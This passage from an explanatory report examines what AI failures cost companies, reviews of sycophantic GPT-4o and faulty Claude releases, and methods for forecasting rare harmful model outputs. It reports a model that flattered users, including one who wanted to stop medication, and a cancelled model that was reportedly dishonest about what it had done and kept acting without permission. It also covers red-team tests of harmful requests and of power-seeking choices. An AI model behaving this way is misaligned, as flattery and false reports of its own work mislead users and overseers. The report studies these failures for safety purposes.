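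The result is still consistent with cyber incidents harming shareholders, since a rough 95% interval, calculated from the corrected figure, runs from a loss of 2.3% to a gain of 0.7%. Celeny and colleagues also found a statistically significant average loss of 1.2% to 1.3%, depending on the method, for one type of incident, the data breach. They tested ten types, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. But earlier studies had also singled out breaches of confidential data, so chance is a less likely explanation.

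The average data breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion, while the median cost was $105 million. The average is much higher because a small percentage of a giant company's value is a huge sum. A reported one-day loss of billions may therefore be an ordinary movement in a very large company's share price.

The same problems probably affect research on AI failures, many of which occur at similar technology companies. Song and colleagues' result may well be right, but with 120 events, a loss of about 1% is hard to distinguish from zero.

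### How customers assign blame

Share prices reflect lawsuits, repairs and competition as well as customers' reactions. Srinivasan and Abi studied those reactions directly in eight experiments, comparing responses to a brand after an algorithm's error with responses after a human's.

In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment company and then rated it. When there was no error, ratings did not differ significantly between a company that relied on algorithms (5.55) and one that relied on employees (5.31). Other participants, who read that an error had lost customers' money, rated the company 4.55 if an algorithm was responsible and 3.63 if a financial manager was.

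In one of the main experiments, 157 people read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had used the phrase "Chinese virus" for Covid-19. They could then donate through the retailer some of the 150 cents they earned in the study. Those told that algorithms had designed the advertisement gave 20.7 cents on average, and those told that managers had designed it gave 7.8. In another experiment, people contributed 3.2 pieces of career advice to a website after an algorithm's mistake and 2.5 after an employee's.

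Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to perceived agency, the capacity to intend and to act. People think an algorithm has less of it than a person does, so they hold the algorithm less responsible and are less negative about the brand.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the charity experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a human at the retailer had caused the error. The average was 6.29 among those told about managers and 5.81 among those told about algorithms, so most people in both groups seem to have blamed humans. Only two of the eight experiments had analysis plans registered in advance. Customers also don't forgive an algorithm completely. In the preliminary study, participants rated the investment company a full point lower after an algorithm's error than after no error.

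The forgiveness also has limits that matter for chatbots. Weingarden, in *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for the American Marketing Association, lists four conditions under which people responded more negatively to an algorithm's error:

- The algorithm had human characteristics, such as a name.
- It used machine learning.
- It did a subjective task, such as choosing clothes for someone.
- It interacted with the customer.

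A modern chatbot often meets all four conditions, so customers will probably blame a company for a chatbot's mistake almost as much as they would for an employee's. This is an inference, because the experiments examined the conditions separately and predate ChatGPT. Independent replications with current chatbots would be much better evidence. People may since have become more forgiving as they got used to chatbots' mistakes, or less forgiving as they came to rely on the answers.

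Weingarden also relays advice for companies whose algorithms make errors. They should publicise that technology supervises the algorithm, but not that people do, because customers respond less negatively to technological supervision. Human supervision may still help fix the error. A company that follows this advice could protect its brand without preventing any failures.

### Insurance and annual reports

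Insurers have a direct interest in estimating what AI failures cost. In the Allianz Risk Barometer, an annual ranking of business risks, AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026, the largest increase of any risk. But confirmed losses have stayed low so far, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast*.

Some insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

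An insurer may exclude a risk only because it can't estimate the losses, so an exclusion does not show that it expects large ones. Oxford Economics, an economic research firm, points out that costs are hard to measure because public incident databases rely partly on volunteers and do not record incidents in a standard way. A company without cover pays for failures itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. An insurer could do more to prevent failures by offering cover only after a company had tested its chatbot.

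Companies have also started to warn shareholders about the risks of AI. Microsoft in 2018 and Alphabet in 2019 wrote in their annual reports that flawed algorithms could harm their brands, as Srinivasan and Abi note. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI, up from 12% in 2023. They mentioned reputational damage most often.

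These warnings are weak evidence that practice has changed, because a company can add a paragraph about reputational risk without doing any more testing. Listed companies in the United States must disclose material risks, and a general warning takes little effort to write and can help in court if shareholders later sue.

### How many companies prepare for incidents

Surveys are more direct evidence, although they rely on what executives report. BSI, the British national standards body, polled more than 850 business leaders in seven countries in August 2025 for *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). *Human by Design* (2026) gives some of BSI's results from the following year, from a poll of 1,287 leaders in nine markets. The 2026 figure for incident processes comes from *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026), a news report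 on BSI's October study.

| Share of organisations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a process for managing AI incidents | 29% | 47% |
| Have an AI governance programme | 24% | 38% |
| Restrict use of unauthorised AI tools | 22% | 27% |

The increase in incident processes is too large to be due to chance in polls of this size, but the two polls covered different countries. In BSI's earlier figures, the share of leaders who said formal processes controlled AI use rose from 15% to 47% between February and August 2025, while the share whose companies included AI in their broader compliance duties fell from 60% to 49%. Companies can hardly have changed that much in six months, so some of the movement probably came from differences in who answered. BSI also certifies companies against a standard for managing AI, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

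According to BSI, 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the year before the 2026 study. If so, at least 28% had a failure and no formal process for dealing with one, even if every organisation without a failure also lacked a process.

The chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) in Stanford University's yearly AI Index reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025. The share of businesses without any responsible AI policy also fell, from 24% to 11%, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

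Companies became less satisfied with how they handled incidents. Between 2024 and 2025, the share that rated their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that rated it as good fell from 39% to 24%, AI News reports. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Companies may have got worse at responding, used AI for more difficult work, or noticed failures that they would have missed a year earlier. IAPP adds that more organisations than in 2024 credited their policies with reducing incidents. None of these surveys counted incidents independently.

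IBM surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI governance in response. This means about 32% of all respondents reported such an incident and a governance change, while about 48% reported an incident but no change. Some organisations in the second group may have decided that their existing rules were adequate.

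A company can have a good process for responding to incidents and still never look for failures in advance. In BSI's 2025 poll, 30% of organisations had a process for assessing the risks of AI. BSI (2026) reports that 35% formally assess how well their AI systems perform. Most of the organisations in these surveys probably buy AI instead of building it, so the figures do not measure how many AI developers test for likely failures.

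### The case for releasing early

Companies also have commercial reasons not to wait. In BSI's 2025 poll, 62% of leaders expected to invest more in AI over the next year, mostly to raise productivity or cut costs. A developer that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor, and users wait longer for a product that might help them. Real use can also reveal failures that tests miss, as Waymo found with construction zones.

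Whether fear of a public failure outweighs these reasons depends on how much the failure would cost. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cut the chance of a public failure from 10% to 4% by testing a product for another month. If a failure costs 0.8% of the company's value, close to the average for cyber incidents, the extra month saves an average of $48 million (0.06 × $800 million). If a failure costs 21%, as in the study of five financial firms, it saves $1.26 billion. A month's lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than $48 million, but for most products it would be worth less than $1.26 billion.

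The better evidence supports a figure closer to the smaller loss, at least for large companies. A failure could be far more serious for a small company with one product, as Song and colleagues' results suggest. A failure can also cost more than the average if it leads to lawsuits or makes regulators suspend a service.

The Bard error shows how one event can create pressure both to test more and to release sooner. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and that it was starting a programme with outside testers. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, less than six weeks after its shares fell. A quick release was a sensible response if investors had punished Google for falling behind Microsoft rather than for Bard's wrong fact about a telescope. OpenAI may have faced the same pressure from Google. The Raines allege that it shortened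 its safety evaluation of GPT-4o to launch before a Google event.

The calculation above also leaves out harm the company does not pay for. If a chatbot's wrong answers cost a million people $10 each, the total harm is $10 million. Few would sue over $10, and many would never find out the answer was wrong, so the company might lose almost nothing.

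## Releases that passed their tests and failed with users, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published reviews of releases that failed with users after the companies had tested them. OpenAI reviewed an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. Anthropic reviewed three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025, and three changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, in March and April 2026. In every case, the company found nothing in its checks that it thought should stop the release, and it corrected the problem after users complained.

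The companies were writing about themselves, and both had customers to keep. Reporters and outside engineers have disputed parts of what they wrote.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran on a new version of a ChatGPT model before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI does | Result for the April 2025 update |
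|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs the model on stored inputs that test mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Has experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests mainly whether malicious users can get dangerous help, and also how the model answers questions on suicide or health | Good enough for release |
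| A/B test | Gives the new version to a small number of users and compares ratings, preferences and usage with the old one | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI could block a release over a poor result on its main safety evaluations. It also measured how often its models invented facts or deceived users, but it used those results mostly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy went against the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

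The flattery came from training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

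An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs-up signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. If the thumbs-up signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins 0.68 to 0.62. If it counts for 45%, the flattering reply wins by the same margin, and the model learns to flatter.

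The A/B test was unlikely to catch this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well on it. A larger test would have had the same flaw and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The average ratings could also miss harm to a few vulnerable users. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people.

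OpenAI had good test results, but a few testers doing spot checks were uneasy. It went ahead with the release, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the review, the software developer Willison (2025) considers this decision the biggest mistake, since the spot checks existed to catch what the automated tests and A/B tests missed.

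Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests.

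The investigation also suggests why the company gave the numbers so much weight. By April 2025, it treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to return daily. Flattery and useful answers may both raise the return rate, so a developer can't tell from that rate alone which one caused an increase.

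OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports of dangerous replies, in which ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another, who described hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them.

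Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and programming than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Rolling back is a quick fix only if the older version doesn't have the same fault, and OpenAI had no release test that could have detected it.

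OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to try an extra phase in which volunteers use a model early, and to announce even subtle updates. Most importantly, hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release. OpenAI also committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when an A/B test looks good.

OpenAI's reason was that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. An overly agreeable tone is a minor annoyance in help with a spreadsheet but can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication.

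OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy earlier. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law links to two public test sets. Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. A test for crude praise might pass a model that flatters more subtly, for instance by taking a user's side in a family quarrel without complimenting them.

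### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

OpenAI's problem was in the model it had trained. A model can also get worse for users without being retrained, because its replies depend on the software and hardware that run it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adjustments. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, explains how three faults overlapped.

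On 5 August Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused another fault. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code contained obvious errors.

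The remaining fault affected how Claude's words are selected. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and a program picks from the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these. A bug in Google's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method miss the most likely token. A workaround for a related problem had hidden the bug since December 2024. In August engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

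Before making a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks, and the company released the change to a small "canary" group first. In a staged release like this, a developer widens access only if no serious problem appears.

None of these steps caught the faults. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that some of the damage did not show up in the tests because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

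A fault of this size changes an average score very little. Suppose Claude answers 90% of questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. These accuracy figures are hypothetical, but the shares of misrouted requests come from Anthropic.

| Share of requests misrouted | Average accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| 0.8% | 89.76% | 0.24 points |
| 16% | 85.2% | 4.8 points |

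With 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, eight times the fall in the early weeks of August. Anthropic would need about 60,000 questions to reduce the margin to 0.24 points, the size of that fall. A test of 1,000 questions would detect the fall in the worst hour, but only if the questions went through the same routing system as customers' requests. If they went to a correctly configured test server instead, the score would stay at 90%.

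A user stuck on the wrong servers would have seen four wrong answers in ten instead of one in ten. Many were stuck because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so follow-up requests usually go to the server that handled the first one. Heavy users were also more likely to run into the fault. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted over the whole period, including the days when the rate was much higher than 0.8%.

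Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so some users had problems while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in traffic.

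By 16 September Anthropic had corrected the routing on its own platforms and on Google's cloud service, but not yet everywhere on Amazon's. It had also reversed the other two changes. It replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and added an automatic check for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

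Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money. Anthropic denied this, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account of the faults makes the denial plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it. Willison welcomed the detail but said Anthropic's reputation for running its models reliably had taken "a notable hit".

### Three changes to Claude Code

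Six months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time caused by Claude Code's harness, the large amount of ordinary software around the model that manages the conversation, gives the model its instructions and lets it edit files. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

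| Date | Change | Purpose | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful | 10 April |
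| 16 April | Told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final reply | Less wordy output | Worse programming | 20 April |

Anthropic's evaluations of the lower effort setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good tradeoff. It told users about the change in the product and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default, and many disliked the result. It seems that the tests measured the loss fairly well and that Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind.

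The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude normally keeps a record of why it made each edit, and without that record it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which a quick test would not include. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

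Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks and seen no drop in any evaluation it ran. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured each removal's effect with a wider range of evaluations. In one of them, the word limits lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size, so outsiders can't judge how far the drop exceeds chance.

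Under the new controls, more of Anthropic's staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers get. The company will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will also need a gradual release and a "soak period" of limited use before the company widens access.

### Disputes over the Claude Code decline

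For weeks before this review, Anthropic had rejected the strongest complaints. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that since February Claude had reasoned less, given up on tasks earlier and begun editing files before it had studied them. VentureBeat reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed her main conclusion. He attributed part of the apparent change to an update that only hid Claude's reasoning, and part to the new default settings. He also denied accusations from others that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code.

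Anthropic's review later confirmed that users had reported real problems, but it didn't confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis. The earliest of the three changes was made on 4 March, so none of them can have caused a decline in February. Cherny had mentioned another change, made on 9 February, that let the model decide how much to reason. Laurenzo may have detected the effects of that change, been misled by the hidden reasoning, or both.

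Outsiders made measurement errors too. On 12 April the account behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. Paul Calcraft, a software researcher, pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and one answer accounted for most of the drop. BridgeBench's post spread widely but was much weaker evidence than Laurenzo's logs.

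There is no agreed figure for how bad the decline was. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that the firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, a figure that covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic's 3% is the effect of the word limits alone on a single evaluation, so the two figures measure different things.

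Some customers doubted Anthropic's motives. It had already tightened usage limits at busy hours to cope with demand, and it told Fortune that its infrastructure was stretched. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to cut costs and used waiting times as "a convenient excuse". Anthropic describes the deletion as an efficiency improvement that would reduce the cost to users of resuming a session, which gives some support to a milder version of this suspicion. But the bug also made Claude Code reprocess more text at each turn, which a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to want, and Anthropic thinks this used up customers' allowances faster.

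Anthropic's slow response did further damage. Some subscribers said they had cancelled, and several told the company publicly that they felt "gaslit". Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, noted in LeadDev that the review came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic wrote that it had begun investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

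### What would have caught each failure

More testing of the same kind would have helped in some of these cases and not in others.

OpenAI's formal tests of GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy. It needed a test that did, or a rule that gave its testers' judgement more weight. For the misrouted requests, Anthropic was measuring roughly the right thing, but the effect was far smaller than the noise. Anthropic needed either an enormous test or one that compared servers with each other, since a 30-point gap between two groups of servers is easy to see with a few hundred questions on each. For the deleted reasoning, the product that staff used differed from the one customers had. To catch that failure, a benchmark of any size would have had to include sessions left idle for an hour.

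The word limits are a mixed case because Anthropic's evaluations measured programming ability but were too narrow to include the kind of task on which performance got worse.

A staged release that lasts long enough can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Suppose 10,000 users of a new version normally send 100 complaints a day, and a fault adds 10 a day. Daily totals vary by about 10 by chance (the square root of 100), so the fault would be hard to detect in one day. Over nine days, the fault adds 90 complaints, while chance variation in the total is only about 30, so a longer soak period makes the fault easier to detect. This works only if users dislike the fault, and the people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model.

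The companies also gave less scrutiny to changes they thought were small. OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Anthropic regarded its change of 29 August as routine, and the word limits were only two sentences in a system prompt. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. But treating every change as a major one would take a lot of work and delay fixes. Automatic tests on every change, which Anthropic now promises for Claude Code's system prompt, are a compromise that takes less work.

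### Whether the new controls have worked

Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2025 it promised more sensitive evaluations and constant testing of the systems that serve customers. Those measures addressed server faults. Six months later, problems in Claude Code came from faults in the harness, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced them at first. After each review, Anthropic added sensible protection against a repeat of the same failure, which is easier than anticipating a new one.

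OpenAI's promises are harder to check from outside. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification and had not disclosed the thresholds a model must meet before release. In June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026), which may provide more evidence.

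The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

But in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of how it behaved. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was reportedly less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Before the changes announced in its 2025 review, OpenAI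 used tests for deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not normally have stopped a launch.

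## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test, 2025 to 2026

Users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o and the faults in Claude within days or weeks because the problems were fairly common. By the rule of three, a test of thousands of queries that finds no failures excludes only the more common ones, so rarer failures can still happen every day in a mass-market product.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then use the queries that come closest to predict how close the worst one will come when the model receives many more queries.

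### Measuring near misses

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a query produces a given unwanted output. An ordinary test samples one answer per query and records whether it was harmful, so it can't distinguish between two queries that both pass, even if their elicitation probabilities are 1% and one in a billion.

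Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Repeated sampling also changed which models looked safest. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

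Estimating p by sampling is slow, since p could still be as high as about 3% after 100 harmless answers. In most of their experiments on harmful requests, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This probability can be computed exactly in a single run by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens. The method ignores every other wording of the same information, so it understates the chance of a harmful answer.

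### Extending the line to more queries

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S for each, meaning the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = a × score + b, to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

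A riskier query has a higher score. A p of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, and a p of 50% gives 0.37. The score can be any number, so extending the line never produces a probability above 100%. The slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest of many values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and log S is then almost straight at the high end. Other data lead to one of two other distributions, for which log S curves. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel case partly by analogy with training, in which a model's error falls in a regular way as computation grows. The main support for the line is how well it fits, though the analogy is suggestive.

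To forecast the worst of n queries, the developer finds the score that one query in n exceeds, so S = 1/n:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

−log n = a × score + b

score = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. The sign matters a great deal. Suppose the ten highest scores give a = −6 and b = −18.5. The correct formula then makes these forecasts:

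| Number of queries | log n | Forecast score | Forecast p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −1.55 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | −1.16 | 4% |
| 1 million | 13.82 | −0.78 | 11% |
| 1 billion | 20.72 | 0.37 | 50% |

With the printed sign, the forecast for the worst of 1,000 queries would be 98.6%.

In this example, a developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failure, because even the worst of them fails only one time in 1,000. But the forecast is that the worst of a million queries will fail about one time in nine. The developer could use this warning to improve the model before release.

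The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which depends on only ten points. If the line gave the same 0.1% at 1,000 queries, the forecast for a million queries would be 5% with a slope of −8 and 29% with a slope of −4.

### Three measures of risk

The p of the worst query, which Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, matters most when someone who finds an effective query can repeat or share it.

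Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p is above a threshold, such as 50%. A developer can read it off the same line. In the example, a p of 50% corresponds to n = 1 billion, so about one query in a billion would cause the failure more often than not.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

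Aggregate risk is the relevant measure for a failure so severe that even one is unacceptable. It can be high even when no single query is likely to cause the failure. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001% and every query is far below the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The failure rate is the average of p over all the queries users send, so it differs from all of these. A model can have a very low failure rate even if one query makes it fail every time.

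### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 different queries for each request. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with results for much larger samples. For worst-query risk, they tested two Claude models from 2024, each before and after it was trained as an assistant.

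They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
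| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |

The baseline does badly because most queries are nowhere near causing a failure, and these queries largely determine the curve's shape. It also underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and its underestimates were usually larger. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a developer who relies on one may release a model that should have been held back.

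When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for worst-query risk, 72% were that close. If the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

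The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that measured something closer to what a developer wants to know. They sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for useful information in any wording. The forecasts were useful but far from precise, with an average error of 17 percentage points for worst-query risk. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would exceed 50%.

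In another experiment, which involved no malicious users, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast whether any would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 points for the line and 12 for the baseline. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

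The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. When the choice was between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from a better one, the forecasts identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six, and the researchers did not have the resources to check a forecast at that scale. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts do not account for distribution shift.

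### Forecasts that were too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from Google and Alibaba, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

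Their analysis divides the error into parts:

Forecast − actual value = noise + curvature − effect of a missing input type + a remainder

The noise comes from which queries a test happens to draw. The highest of 1,000 scores should be about a one-in-1,000 score, but about one test in ten will include a score so high that only one query in 10,000 exceeds it. The distribution of this noise is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points and the usual way of estimating S, the noise makes forecasts too high on average, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that they overestimated more often than they underestimated.

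How far the highest scores depart from a straight line as queries get rarer varies by model. If they rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high.

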